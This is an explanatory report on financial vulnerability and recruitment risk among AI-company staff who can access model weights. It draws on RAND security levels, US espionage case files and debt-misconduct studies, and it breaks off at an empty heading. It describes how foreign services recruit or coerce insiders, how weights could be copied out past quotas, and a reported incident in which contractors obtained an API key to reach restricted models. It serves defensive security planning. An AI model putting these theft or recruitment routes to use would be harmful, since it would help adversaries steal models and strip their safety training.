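# Financial vulnerability and recruitment risk among staff with access to model weights

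## Who can reach model weights, and how insiders are compromised

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run and alter the model. At every company that builds advanced models, some people can copy the weights or let someone else copy them, which makes them targets for foreign intelligence services and criminals. Governments have long worried about their own secrets in the same way, and the officials who vet government staff treat money trouble as a warning sign.

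Checking employees' finances has drawbacks, so an AI company needs some answer to two questions before it does so. The first is how strongly financial distress (recorded trouble meeting obligations, such as serious delinquency, bankruptcy, repossession or foreclosure) predicts that a trusted employee will misuse access. The second is how recruiters now find and approach trusted employees online.

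### What a copy is worth

Models are expensive to train but cost very little to run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the computing cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). These figures are dated, but they show how much a thief saves by not having to gather the data, do the research or buy most of the chips. To run the stolen weights, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (how its parts connect), which it may be possible to infer from the weights.

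A thief can also strip out a stolen model's safety training, and the company then has no say in who uses the model or for what, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, described models that find unknown software vulnerabilities without help. He reported that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea already use AI agents to scout targets, break in and steal data. If these groups had their own copy of the weights, they could do this without a company logging their queries or closing their accounts.

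Using a model differs from holding its weights, because a company can end someone's access to a model but cannot recall a copy of the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that came to light in April 2026, in which a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software call a model. They used it to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable at the time. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took weights.

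### Which jobs carry weight access

Weight access is the ability to read, copy or move model weights, or to grant others that ability. Because it covers granting access, the definition includes people who never work on a model.

Researchers use model weights to fine-tune models and study how they work internally, and RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research needs the full weights. According to Thiergart, some weights were still stored on researchers' laptops in May 2025. Infrastructure engineers move weights between machines and configure the storage that holds them. Security administrators manage encryption keys, permissions and the logs that would show a theft, so a dishonest one could copy the weights and hide the evidence.

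Data-centre technicians may have no login, but physical access to a machine usually leads to its data. This is true even of encrypted disks, because an intruder can leave a device that records passwords or keys when a legitimate user next signs in. RAND includes cleaners and maintenance crews in this risk because they work in the same rooms. People at outside firms can also have access, including consultants who configure servers, staff at services that manage cloud spending, and security contractors who handle alerts. Sometimes another organisation runs the model on its own premises, which gives its staff access too.

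Experts disagree about how many people should be authorised to access model weights. At the level of security meant to withstand insiders, RAND would let 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Some of the experts it interviewed wanted the number of authorised people in the low tens, while others thought cutting that far was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

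Much of the protection comes from limiting how much data each researcher can take out. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte per researcher per month. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need about 83 years to take out a one-terabyte model. But the company should assume that a compressed or partial copy a tenth of the size might be good enough, which would take one researcher about eight years, or fifty working together two months. Such limits work regardless of anyone's finances, and they reduce the number of people who could steal the model and whose debts the company therefore has reason to examine.

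### Security levels and where companies stand

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker a system can probably stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the levels to the know-how behind models and reproduces the original definitions, including roughly what resources each kind of attack involves.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation |
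|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far less money but with access |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
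| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's security benchmarks first cover insider threats at SL3, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2.

Companies do not announce which security level (SL) they have reached. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some well behind. A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, placed them at roughly SL3 and noted a few stronger measures at Anthropic, such as letting only approved programs run. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists controls against weight theft among the protections for its more capable models. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* puts companies at least several years from even a reduced version of SL5, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues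 (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have begun to write down what SL5 would require. These are informed estimates rather than audits, though they roughly agree.

Even a solid SL3 would leave a gap, because the insider in that row of the table has only an employee's own resources. If a foreign service pays, coaches and equips an engineer, that engineer has the same access plus the resources of an SL4 or SL5 attacker, and SL3 does not guarantee protection against that combination.

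### Routes to insider compromise

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, define an insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". Insider compromise is a narrower term for an authorised person deliberately misusing access, alone or for an outside party. It excludes carelessness, although mistakes cause much of the trouble that comes from insiders. Martin and Mercer believe insiders can do the most harm when a capable outsider, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs them.

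Some insiders volunteer, perhaps by approaching a foreign embassy or a rival company, while others are recruited. According to RAND, recruiters often begin by looking for people who have access and are vulnerable or influential in some way. They then make contact at a conference, socially or online, frequently under a false identity and with an attractive business or academic proposal. They don't have to mention espionage, so some recruits never learn whom they are serving. A recruiter can disguise a bribe as a fee for trying out a new product, or fit the story to the target's convictions, for instance by telling an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that the files will help to slow it down.

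Coercion relies on a threat instead of an inducement. The threat may be violence, prison, financial ruin or harm to relatives. Recruiters can also create leverage by talking the target into a small breach, such as copying one file, and then threatening to report it. A person who was first recruited with money can therefore continue out of fear.

An employee who is leaving may copy files to help a career or a start-up, without any spy being involved. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat former employees as a separate leak route, which even the least capable attackers can exploit. However, they are writing about know-how, which people can remember and give away in conversation. Nobody can memorise terabytes of weights, so the danger to weights is mostly before departure, while the employee's login still works.

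An intelligence service may also plant an insider by preparing a candidate before the company hires them. Martin and Mercer consider this less common, since most known insiders turned after joining.

Debt matters more for some of these kinds of compromise than others. It could push somebody to volunteer, make a recruiter's money more attractive, or give a blackmailer leverage. It seems less likely to matter much for a planted candidate or an engineer who takes a few files to a better-paid job.

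### Three explanations for a link with money trouble

If people with serious debts are more common among compromised insiders than among their colleagues, the simplest explanation is that they need money and somebody will pay for what they can access. Researchers who code espionage cases call this motive "need" and distinguish it from "greed", the desire for more money, which doesn't require debt.

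The debt and the betrayal might instead share a cause, such as low self-control. A person who puts immediate rewards ahead of later consequences may overspend and may also break rules at work. If so, paying off the debt would change little. Martin and Mercer cite evidence that employees are slightly more likely to harm their organisation if they are manipulative, psychopathic or narcissistic. This gives some support to the idea that character matters, but the effect is small and none of those traits is low self-control.

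Or the recruiter may be responsible for the pattern. If recruiters look for people in debt, more debtors will receive offers, and more will end up as recruits, even if they are no more willing than anyone else. This is the targeting explanation. Its relation to motive fits into one line:

P(recruited | debt) = P(approached | debt) × P(agrees | approached, debt)

The share of debtors who become recruits equals the share whom recruiters approach multiplied by the share of those approached who agree. If debtors become recruits at three times the rate of their colleagues, recruiters may be approaching them three times as often, debtors may be agreeing three times as often, or both rates may be higher, such as one and a half times for approaches and twice for agreement. A list of convicted spies cannot distinguish between these explanations because it leaves out everyone who refused.

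The most useful evidence would be records of everyone recruiters approached, including those who refused. If debtors and non-debtors agree at the same rate once approached, targeting explains why debtors are overrepresented among recruits. No recruiter picks out volunteers, so heavy debt among them would mean that targeting cannot be the full explanation.

Debt may be linked to misconduct because people need the money or because the same character traits lead to both, and telling these explanations apart takes a different kind of evidence. If need is the cause, risk should rise after the debt appears and fall once it clears, and medical debt should raise it as much as debt from years of overspending. Old, repaid debts should predict misconduct nearly as well as current ones if character is the cause, while debts from illness should predict little. Debtors should also commit more breaches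 that bring them no money, such as careless handling of files.

The cleanest test would be an experiment that relieved the debts of some employees, chosen by lottery. A drop in misconduct among them, compared with the other employees, would be strong evidence against the view that personal traits alone explain the link between debt and misconduct. It would not show whether debt gives people a motive or makes recruiters target them, since relieving debt would reduce both. Insider compromise is also so rare that the experimenters would have to measure a more common form of misconduct, such as petty theft, and argue that the result applies to compromise.

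The three explanations can all be true at once, but they call for different remedies. If debt supplies the motive, employers have reason to help staff out of debt. If an underlying trait explains the link, they have reason to take care in hiring. If recruiters target people in debt, employers have reason to keep staff debts hidden from recruiters and make approaches easy to report. Nobody should yet be confident about how much each explanation contributes, because Martin and Mercer describe practitioners as still struggling to find valid predictors of insider risk and call the evidence base weak.

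### What personnel security does

Personnel security means ensuring that people with access are trustworthy and remain so. Martin and Mercer divide it into measures taken before an organisation trusts someone, measures taken afterwards, and foundations such as governance and culture. For a company that holds model weights, this means hiring checks, ongoing checks, support for staff and limits on access.

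Hiring checks confirm identity, work history and any criminal record, and may look for large debts, which could expose a person to pressure. They can find only problems that already exist. Most known insiders turned after they were hired, so much depends on continuing checks, which include monitoring of computer use and reports from colleagues. RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Support for staff includes counselling, help with money problems and a confidential way to report a suspicious approach. Limits on access, such as the output quota, reduce what any one person can take, so the company depends less on judging character correctly.

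### Why spy cases are only a partial guide

Many of the assumptions in personnel security about money and betrayal come from cases of government employees who spied, but many AI company staff are in a different financial position. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites reports that OpenAI let current and former staff sell up to $30 million of shares each in October 2025, and that about 600 people sold $6.6 billion in total, an average of $11 million. Financial need is unlikely to be common in that group, but greed may be, and so may debts far larger than a government clerk could run up. Data-centre technicians and vendors' staff seldom have such shares, so the government cases may be a better guide to their risk.

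Thiergart says a very high proportion of technical staff are not US citizens and considers the government's clearance process too slow for the industry. Employees with family abroad may also be easier to coerce through relatives, whatever their credit record.

The case files, too, are incomplete, because they include only people whom investigators caught. Martin and Mercer warn that capable insiders hide well and that organisations tend to mistake an absence of known cases for an absence of risk. Investigators may miss theft of model weights more often than other spying, because the thief may need to succeed only once. A spy in a ministry is often most valuable when they stay in place and report for years, which gives debts, unexplained cash and odd behaviour time to show.

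## What the case files of convicted spies show

In 1986 the US Department of Defense set up a research centre, PERSEREC, after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had sold secrets to the Soviet Union for almost 20 years. The centre built a database of American spies and used it in a series of reports that quantified the old belief that people spy for money. The fourth report, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), covered 209 people.

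Analysts compiled the files from newspaper reports, biographies, court papers and other published accounts. Following a codebook, they recorded each spy's age, job, clearance, debts and contacts, and judged why the person had spied, ranking the motives when they saw more than one. Courts convicted most of the 209 spies, but the files also include a few who defected, killed themselves before trial or received immunity.

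Herbig groups the spies by when they began: 68 between 1947 and 1979, 74 in the 1980s, and 67 from 1990 onwards. Nearly everyone in the first two cohorts passed or tried to pass state secrets to a foreign government. In the latest cohort only 78% did, because the authorities had begun to treat other offences as espionage, including leaks to the press, breaches of export controls and theft of trade secrets. Trade-secret theft is the closest of these to copying model weights, but all the newer categories together include only about 15 people.

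### Money as a motive

Money is the most common main motive in every cohort, though it leads by only one person in the latest. The table uses Herbig's counts. The percentages for money as a motive of any strength are those counts divided by the number of people.

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Money the only motive | 20 (29%) | 26 (35%) | 7 (10%) |
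| Money the only or primary motive | 30 (44%) | 47 (63%) | 25 (37%) |
| Money a motive of any strength | 41 (60%) | 58 (78%) | 37 (55%) |
| Money as a share of all motives recorded | 41% | 45% | 28% |
| Divided loyalties the only or primary motive | 15 (22%) | 13 (18%) | 24 (35%) |

The 28% in the table is money's share of all recorded motives, though Herbig's own summary words it as a share of people. Analysts recorded 134 motives for the 67 people in the latest cohort, and 37 of those motives were money. Each person can have a given motive only once, so money was a motive for 37 people, or 55% of the cohort.

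Between the first cohort and the latest, money fell from 41% to 28% of recorded motives, but the share of spies who had money among their motives fell only from 60% to 55%. Analysts recorded about one and a half motives for each early spy and about two for each recent one, so each motive now makes up a smaller share of the total. Recent spies may have had more mixed reasons, or journalists may have written more about them. The decline is clearer among people who spied only for money.

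The 1980s stand out for the many young, low-ranking servicemen who tried to sell secrets, usually without success. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, found money among the motives of 59 of 73 military spies (81%), compared with 45 of 77 civilians (58%). They suggested that people who are poorly paid, or merely feel underpaid, may try to make money from their access. Only a quarter of the latest cohort served in the military, so the smaller share of military spies may partly explain why money became a less common motive.

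Divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause over the United States, rose from 18% in the 1980s to 35%. Herbig attributes the rise partly to easier travel and communication, and partly to a larger share of people in sensitive jobs having foreign ties. She also points out that the database had expanded to include more kinds of offence, which accounts for some of the increase.

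The trend has even shifted between editions of the same database. Herbig (2008), in *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, concluded that money had not been the primary motivation since 1990. Only one of the 37 people in her latest cohort had spied purely for money, or 7% of those with a single motive. By 2017 the cohort had grown to 67, through both new cases and older ones that had only just come to light. Seven of the 67 had spied purely for money, or 32% of those with a single motive. Money again ranked first among motives, but it led divided loyalties by only 25 people to 24, so a few more arrests could reverse the order again.

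### Debt, greed and unexplained wealth

People who spied for money were not necessarily in debt. The most useful evidence on debt in the 2017 report is a table of personal crises, which combines all three cohorts and can count the same person in several rows.

| What the files report | People | Share of 209 |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble with debt before spying | 68 | 33% |
| Unexplained affluence while spying | 44 | 21% |
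| Wanting money, or greed, before spying | 36 | 17% |
| Financial irresponsibility before spying | 22 | 11% |
| Marital problems before spying | 20 | 10% |
| Immediate financial crisis that set off the spying | 16 | 8% |
| Conflict at work or with another person that set off the spying | 16 | 8% |

Herbig separates problems that build up over months from the event that finally sets off the spying. Somebody might struggle through an expensive divorce, for example, until one more lawyer's bill arrives. In the files, debt is usually the slow kind of problem. Debt trouble was recorded for 68 people and an immediate financial crisis for 16. At least 52 of the debtors therefore had no recorded crisis, and an employer waiting for an emergency would have missed most of them.

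Unexplained affluence appears only after the spying has begun, so it can help to catch a spy but not to predict who will become one. Of the 84 people whom Herbig and Wiskoff counted as spying mainly or only for money, half bought things that seemed beyond their means. One was Herbert Boeckenhaupt, an Air Force sergeant with a taste for sports cars. Such spending would be harder to notice at an AI company where colleagues have sold shares for millions of dollars, because a new house there would not seem suspicious.

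The same report had enough detail to separate need from greed in 64 of the 84 money cases, and found debt in half of them and greed in a fifth. Debt was also more common than greed in Herbig's 2008 figures, which cover everyone in the database and not only the money cases. Debt was one cause of spying for 36% of the first cohort, 40% of the second and 30% of the third, while greed without debt was a cause for 6%, 11% and 11%.

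These labels can depend on who applies them. Harold Nicholson, a senior CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in 1994, months after a bitter divorce that left him with three children to raise and alimony that took a quarter of his salary. He told the court he wanted the money to give his children a better life. The prosecutor blamed greed, saying that "an awful lot of people get divorced and don't spy for the Russians". Nicholson admitted to receiving $300,000, which would fit either explanation.

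Debt in the files is also a broader category than recorded financial distress. The 2008 report counted only two bankruptcies in each cohort, or six among 173 people. A credit check would have revealed some of the other debtors. Bruce Ott, an airman who offered documents to people he took for Soviet agents in 1986, had bounced cheques, overused his credit cards and had his car repossessed. Others may have felt poor while paying their bills on time, and the published figures do not show how many of the 68 belong in each group.

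Debt has also become slightly less common with each edition. The 2002 report linked debt to the spying of 58 of 150 people (39%), the 2008 report to that of 63 of 173 (36%), and the 2017 report found debt trouble in 68 of 209 (33%). From the first report to the last, the database grew by 59 people, but the number with debt problems rose by only ten. Part of the drop may be due to changes in the category's wording and thin press coverage of some later cases. Still, the newer cases give little reason to expect debt to be as common among future spies as it was among those of the Cold War.

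In one case, fear of the vetting system helped drive a man to spy. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence company Northrop, ran up debts when his marriage failed in 1984. His five-yearly security review was approaching, and he feared that investigators would discover the debts and take away his clearance, and that he would then lose his job. He tried to sell documents on stealth aircraft to the Soviet Union before that could happen, but the FBI intercepted him. Herbig and Wiskoff do not report how many other people reasoned as he did, but staff who expect to lose their jobs over debt have a reason to hide it.

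### Volunteers, recruits and their pay

Analysts know how 66 of the 67 people in the latest cohort began spying. Thirty-nine (59%) volunteered and 27 (41%) were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 16 people, only about a quarter of the cohort, while friends recruited eight and relatives three. Volunteers most often began by contacting an embassy, though a few made their offer over the internet.

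Herbig and Wiskoff found money among the motives of roughly 70% of volunteers and roughly 70% of recruits. Targeting can explain debt among recruits but not among volunteers, so if it were the main reason for the link with money, one would expect recruits to show that motive more often. This test is rough, since people can want money without being in debt, but it is evidence against targeting as the full explanation.

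Recruiters have used debt. In 1958 a Soviet agent approached Nelson Drummond, a US Navy clerk, as Drummond walked home from work in London. The agent already knew that Drummond was chronically short of money, and offered him £250. Drummond then spied for five years.

Most spies earn little for the risk they take. Herbig found that 68% of those in the latest cohort received nothing, up from 35% in the first cohort and 60% in the second. The 68% is based on the 50 people for whom payment information is public, 34 of whom were unpaid. If the other 17 people in the cohort had all been paid, the unpaid share would still be about half.

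Some of the two-thirds of recent spies who went unpaid may still have wanted money. Of the 94 unpaid people across all three cohorts, 46 got nothing because the authorities stopped them before they could deliver anything, and another 24 acted out of loyalty to a cause or country and did not ask for payment. The unpaid category therefore includes people who were desperate for cash but were caught in an FBI sting, as well as people who refused money out of conviction.

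Among those in the latest cohort who received money, nine got between $10,000 and $99,999 and three got between $100,000 and $999,999. Herbig found nobody who had started spying since 1990 and made $1 million, although four earlier spies had. Sums like these could tempt a contractor with credit-card debts, or a researcher whose wealth is in shares they cannot yet sell.

### The Kuo network and Aldrich Ames

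Categories such as need and greed leave out much of what happens between a recruiter and a recruit. In Herbig's account of Tai Shen Kuo and his two American sources, for example, the analysts put money first among the motives of all three men, but each also had other reasons.

Kuo came from Taiwan to Louisiana in 1972 on a tennis scholarship, became a US citizen and went into the furniture trade. When he expanded his business to China, a friend introduced him to a man who worked with one of the government-backed "friendship associations" that host foreign visitors and also collect intelligence. The man became Kuo's backer and then his handler, and encouraged him to find out from friends in government what the US was planning for Taiwan.

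One of those friends was James Fondren, a neighbour whom Kuo knew from the country club. Fondren had recently retired from the Air Force and wanted to start a consulting business. Kuo suggested that he write opinion papers for an acquaintance in Hong Kong, whom Kuo described as an academic. Fondren wrote 30 papers between 1997 and 2008 at $800 to $1,500 each, which comes to between $24,000 and $45,000. His business never had another client. He was already being paid for the papers when he went back to work for the government in 2001 with a Top Secret clearance. He kept writing, and some of the papers now contained classified material, though no stranger had ever asked him to spy.

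Kuo met his second source, Gregg Bergersen, at a party in 2006. Bergersen analysed weapons sales at the Pentagon and hoped to leave for a well-paid consulting job. Kuo said he was setting up a defence consulting firm in Taiwan and would need partners. He took Bergersen to restaurants and on trips to Las Vegas, where Kuo paid for Bergersen's gambling. He first asked for unclassified reports, and later for secret ones. A hidden FBI camera in a rental car filmed Kuo putting folded banknotes into Bergersen's shirt pocket while Bergersen worried aloud about going to jail. Bergersen believed the information was going to Taiwan, a US partner, but it was going to China.

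The analysts listed Bergersen's motives as money, a wish to please a generous friend, and the career boost he expected from the partnership. He denied that money was a motive and blamed his addictions to alcohol and gambling. Fondren's motives were money and perhaps recognition. Kuo's were money, loyalty to China and the thrill of a double life.

Herbig mentions no pressing debts for any of the three. A review of Bergersen's finances might have found the gambling, unless Kuo's generosity had kept it off his accounts, but it would probably not have found the promised partnership. Fondren's fees would have looked like the income of a small consultancy. Asking staff to declare outside work and offers of work would have been more useful here than checking what they owed. An AI company is likely to have people in similar positions, such as an engineer who is thinking about a start-up and meets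 a friendly investor.

The FBI found the network through another investigation, of an engineer in California who was passing information to China. Agents searched the engineer's home and saw the names of Kuo and his handler in an address book. They followed Kuo, listened to his calls and arrested him in February 2008 at Fondren's house. That led them to investigate Fondren, whom they arrested the following year.

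Even real debt can be a misleading explanation for spying. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from the 1980s until his arrest in 1994, apparently began because he needed $50,000 to pay off debts. In later interviews he agreed that he had done it for the money, but said the money mattered because of what it showed about him: "It said Rick Ames was not a failure." The debt may explain why he began when he did, but he became one of the four spies in the database who made $1 million or more, and he carried on long after he could have repaid it.

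Ames was speaking after his conviction, when he had good reason to look for a more interesting motive than debt. However, a psychiatrist who interviewed three other spies, and whose work Herbig summarises, reached a similar view. He thought that money was usually the surface motive and that an intolerable sense of personal failure lay beneath it. If he is right, an employer who pays off a debt may relieve the immediate pressure but leave the sense of failure in place. Three interviews are too few to show how common this pattern is.

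Foreign intelligence services know that motives change, and urge their officers to persuade new sources to accept money early, even those who claim not to want any. Seventeen of the 150 spies in the 2002 report admitted that they started for another reason but continued for the pay. In such cases, money helps explain why the spying continued, but an employer checking for financial trouble beforehand might have found none.

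### Spies whom nobody caught, and colleagues who never spied

In *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, the first report in the series, Wood and Wiskoff (1992) cautioned that public sources could not show how many spies had gone undetected. This would distort the percentages little if undetected spies had the same motives as detected ones, but there is some evidence that their motives differ.

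In the 2002 report, money was a motive for 34 of the 39 people caught before they passed any information (87%), but for only 70 of the 111 who passed some (63%). People who want money have to find a buyer and negotiate, which gives investigators a chance to pose as the buyer. Spies who were never caught presumably resemble those who succeeded for a time more than those who failed at the first attempt. If so, the case files overstate how often money motivates spies.

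The files probably also overstate the share of volunteers. Wood and Wiskoff found that 40 of 43 recruits passed information, whereas volunteers made up 91% of the people intercepted at the first attempt. An amateur who phones an embassy is easier to notice than someone a professional has chosen and trained. The fact that 59% of the latest cohort were volunteers is therefore not a reason for an AI company to worry less about recruiters.

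Government policy also affects how many cases become public. Before the late 1970s, officials often preferred to deal with spies quietly because a trial could expose secrets. New laws then made prosecution easier, and the number of public cases jumped. The apparent wave of spying for money in the 1980s therefore came partly from a greater willingness to prosecute.

Two further problems affect the debt figures, one making them too low and the other too high. First, the press describes famous spies in detail and obscure ones in a few lines. When the sources don't mention debt, the analysts cannot count it, but the person remains in the total of 209, so 33% is too low. Second, after an arrest, reporters and prosecutors examine a spy's finances much more closely than anyone examines a colleague's. Ordinary credit-card balances can then count as "trouble with debt", especially if the spy took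 money. There is no way to tell from the published reports which error is larger.

The database is also limited to US citizens, so it omits Yu Xin Kang, a Chinese national who carried Kuo's documents to Beijing. It therefore provides no direct evidence about the many technical staff at AI companies who are not American.

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. Four-fifths of the 150 spies in the 2002 report had shown at least one kind of behaviour that counts against a person in US security vetting, such as debt, heavy drinking or drug use. Herbig and Wiskoff said they could not tell whether this differed from the rate among other people with clearances. They were equally careful about the finding that 27% of the spies had been through a personal crisis shortly before they began spying, since most people have some upheaval in any eight-month period. Herbig added in her 2008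 report that the vetting criteria may be useful for screening applicants but do not predict who will become a spy.

The case files don't show how common debt trouble was among the spies' honest colleagues, so they can't establish whether people in debt are more likely to spy. With 68 spies in debt trouble and 141 without it, the odds of debt among spies are 68 to 141, or about 0.48. If 10% of their honest colleagues had similar trouble, the colleagues' odds would be 0.11. Dividing the spies' odds by the colleagues' odds gives an odds ratio of about 4.3. Because spying is so rare, this means that people in debt would be roughly four times as likely to spy as people without debt. If 20% of colleagues had such trouble, the ratio would be 1.9. If a third did, it would be about 1, and debt would not help predict who was likely to spy.

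Even the highest of these ratios would leave the risk from any one person very small. The 2008 report counted 41 known spies active in 1985, the peak year, when 4.3 million people held Defense Department clearances. That is about one in 100,000. However, some of the 41 had no clearance or worked elsewhere, and the count leaves out undetected spies. If a third of spies were in debt but only a tenth of cleared staff were, the rate among those in debt would be a little over three in 100,000.

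## Studies with a comparison group

The case files show how common debt was among spies, but not how common it was among their coworkers. Thompson counted both for a 2003 doctoral dissertation, *A Study of the Vulnerability Factors in Espionage by the Trusted Insider*. Since then, a few researchers have looked at whether money trouble is associated with kinds of misconduct that are common enough to study in large samples.

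### Forty spies and forty colleagues

Thompson compared 40 Americans caught spying with 40 members of the US intelligence community who had presumably never spied, matched on sex, age, military status, marital status and education. In a white paper on the US clearance rules, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence calls this the only known comparison of caught spies with matched non-spies. The consultancy EASI Consult (2010) reviewed the research on money and security for the same series and rated Thompson's study the most persuasive evidence available.

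Thompson defined "financial issues" by events that normally leave a record: bankruptcy, repossession or foreclosure, a payment more than 90 days overdue, or being sued over money. Nineteen of the 40 spies (47.5%) had experienced at least one of these, compared with four of the 40 colleagues (10%).

Financial problems were nearly five times as common among the spies as among the colleagues (47.5% against 10%, a ratio of 4.75). To compare how likely people with and without financial problems are to spy, the right figure is the odds ratio rather than this ratio, and it is higher. The odds of having financial problems were 19 to 21 (0.90) among the spies and 4 to 36 (0.11) among the colleagues, which gives an odds ratio of about 8.1.

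The two figures differ because they use different baselines. When spying is rare, a person with financial problems is 4.75 times as likely to be a spy as the average member of the workforce. A person without such problems is 0.58 times as likely as the average member (52.5% of spies had no financial problems, against 90% of colleagues). Comparing a person with financial problems to one without them means dividing 4.75 by 0.58, which again gives 8.1.

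The study included only 80 people, so the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from roughly 2.4 to 27. Much of that width comes from having only four colleagues with financial problems. If Thompson had happened to pick eight colleagues with such problems, the odds ratio would have been 3.6, and with two it would have been 17.

That interval ignores the matching. If Thompson paired each spy with one particular colleague, the proper calculation uses only the pairs in which one person had financial problems and the other did not. The published totals don't show how many pairs were of each kind, but they do imply an odds ratio of at least 4.75. The ratio is lowest if all four colleagues with problems were paired with spies who had none, which leaves 19 pairs in which only the spy had problems and four in which only the colleague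 did. Even a split of 19 to 4 would occur by chance in only about one in 400 studies if there were no real difference, so sampling error is not the main worry.

Bias is a bigger problem, because Thompson relied on self-reports. A convicted spy has little left to hide and may blame debt because it sounds better than vanity or spite. An intelligence officer with a clearance might not want to mention a missed payment. Both tendencies would make the gap between the groups look larger than it was.

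It is also unclear whether the financial problems came before the spying. Thompson collected the information after the spies had been caught, and EASI Consult's account of the definition of financial issues gives no cut-off date. An arrest ends a salary and brings legal bills, so some of the foreclosures and lawsuits could have resulted from the arrest. In *The Psychology of Espionage*, an article in a CIA journal, Wilder (2017) warned that signs that were easy to miss at the time seem obvious once someone is known to be a spy. All 40 spies had also been caught. If people who want money are easier to catch, as the case files suggest, this would also raise Thompson's figure.

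Financial problems were probably more common among these spies than among their colleagues. But nearly all the likely errors would inflate the odds ratio, so eight is better treated as a high estimate than as a central one.

### What a prediction would require

EASI Consult sorted the research into three levels according to how directly it bears on security breaches. Level 1 studies link a person's financial history to breaches. Level 2 studies link financial history to similar misconduct at work, such as theft from an employer. Level 3 studies link the character traits behind financial history, such as poor self-control, to that similar misconduct. Most of the evidence was at Level 3, the least direct level, with little at Level 1 and almost nothing at Level 2.

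Besides Thompson's dissertation, Level 1 contained Herbig's database of spies and a 1992 study by Stone. Stone coded the histories of 100 caught spies and found a moderate relation between money as a motive and a record of financial problems. The study included no non-spies, and EASI Consult considered its statistical method unstable because most of the traits Stone coded were absent in nearly everyone.

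The consultancy found broad support for the assumption that financial problems create a risk of later breaches, but it also found that no Level 1 study had shown how accurately past finances predict them. These findings are compatible because a trait can be more common among spies and still be of little use for identifying them. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to record the finances of a large group of employees and then track who later committed a breach.

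No such study exists for espionage, because espionage is so rare that researchers would need to follow too many people. If one person in 1,000 eventually misused their access, researchers would need to follow 40,000 people to observe 40 cases, as many as Thompson had. If the rate were about one in 100,000, as the 1985 count of known spies suggests, they would need four million. All the frontier AI companies together do not have that many people with weight access, so researchers will never be able to answer the question from those companies' records alone.

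### Past debts and misconduct at work

Misconduct with money is far more common than spying. Oppler, Lyons, Ricks and colleagues (2008) studied 2,519 employees of a US federal agency, and theirs was the only sizeable Level 2 study that EASI Consult could find. (The other was a set of three industrial espionage cases, of which one involved an employee who sold secrets to a competitor for $160,000 over eight years.)

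The employees had all completed a government background questionnaire. Oppler and colleagues used two of its answers: whether the person had been through bankruptcy, a tax lien or a court judgment for debt in the past seven years, and whether they were more than 180 days behind on any debt. They then looked up the same people in a database of financial misconduct at work, which covered theft, misuse of credit cards and funds, illegal gifts, and unpaid debts.

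Of the 469 employees with past financial problems, 147 (31.3%) had at least one incident of misconduct, compared with 371 (18.1%) of the 2,050 without such problems. The correlation (phi, which ranges from –1 to 1) was 0.13, weak by the usual standards of social science. The table compares this result with Thompson's.

| | Thompson | Oppler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People studied | 80 | 2,519 |
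| Outcome | Espionage | Financial misconduct at work |
| Past financial problems among those with the outcome | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 147 of 518 (28.4%) |
| Past financial problems among everyone else | 4 of 40 (10%) | 322 of 2,001 (16.1%) |
| Odds ratio | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| 95% interval | 2.4 to 27 | 1.6 to 2.6 |

The larger study has a much narrower interval and a much smaller effect. If the agency had refused to hire anyone with past financial problems, it would have turned away 147 of the 518 people who later had an incident and still hired the other 371 (72%). It would also have turned away 322 people with no incident on file, more than two for each of the 147.

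Even the odds ratio of 2.1 may be too high, because the misconduct database included failure to pay debts. Someone who was behind on their debts before joining the agency, and still is, could have counted as both a debtor and a case of misconduct. On the other hand, the sample contained only people the agency had hired. If it had already rejected the applicants with the worst records, the remaining debtors would be a relatively safe group, and the link among all applicants could be stronger. There is no good way to tell which bias is larger.

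The same data can be used to check Thompson's comparison group. Almost 19% of Oppler's federal employees had past financial problems, compared with only 10% of Thompson's intelligence staff, even though Oppler counted payments as late after 180 days instead of 90. Some difference is to be expected, because intelligence agencies vet people more closely than most of the government does. But if the true rate among the spies' colleagues had been 19%, Thompson's odds ratio would have been about four instead of eight. An odds ratio between two and five seems easier to defend, though that range rests on judgement as much as on data.

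### Could character explain the link?

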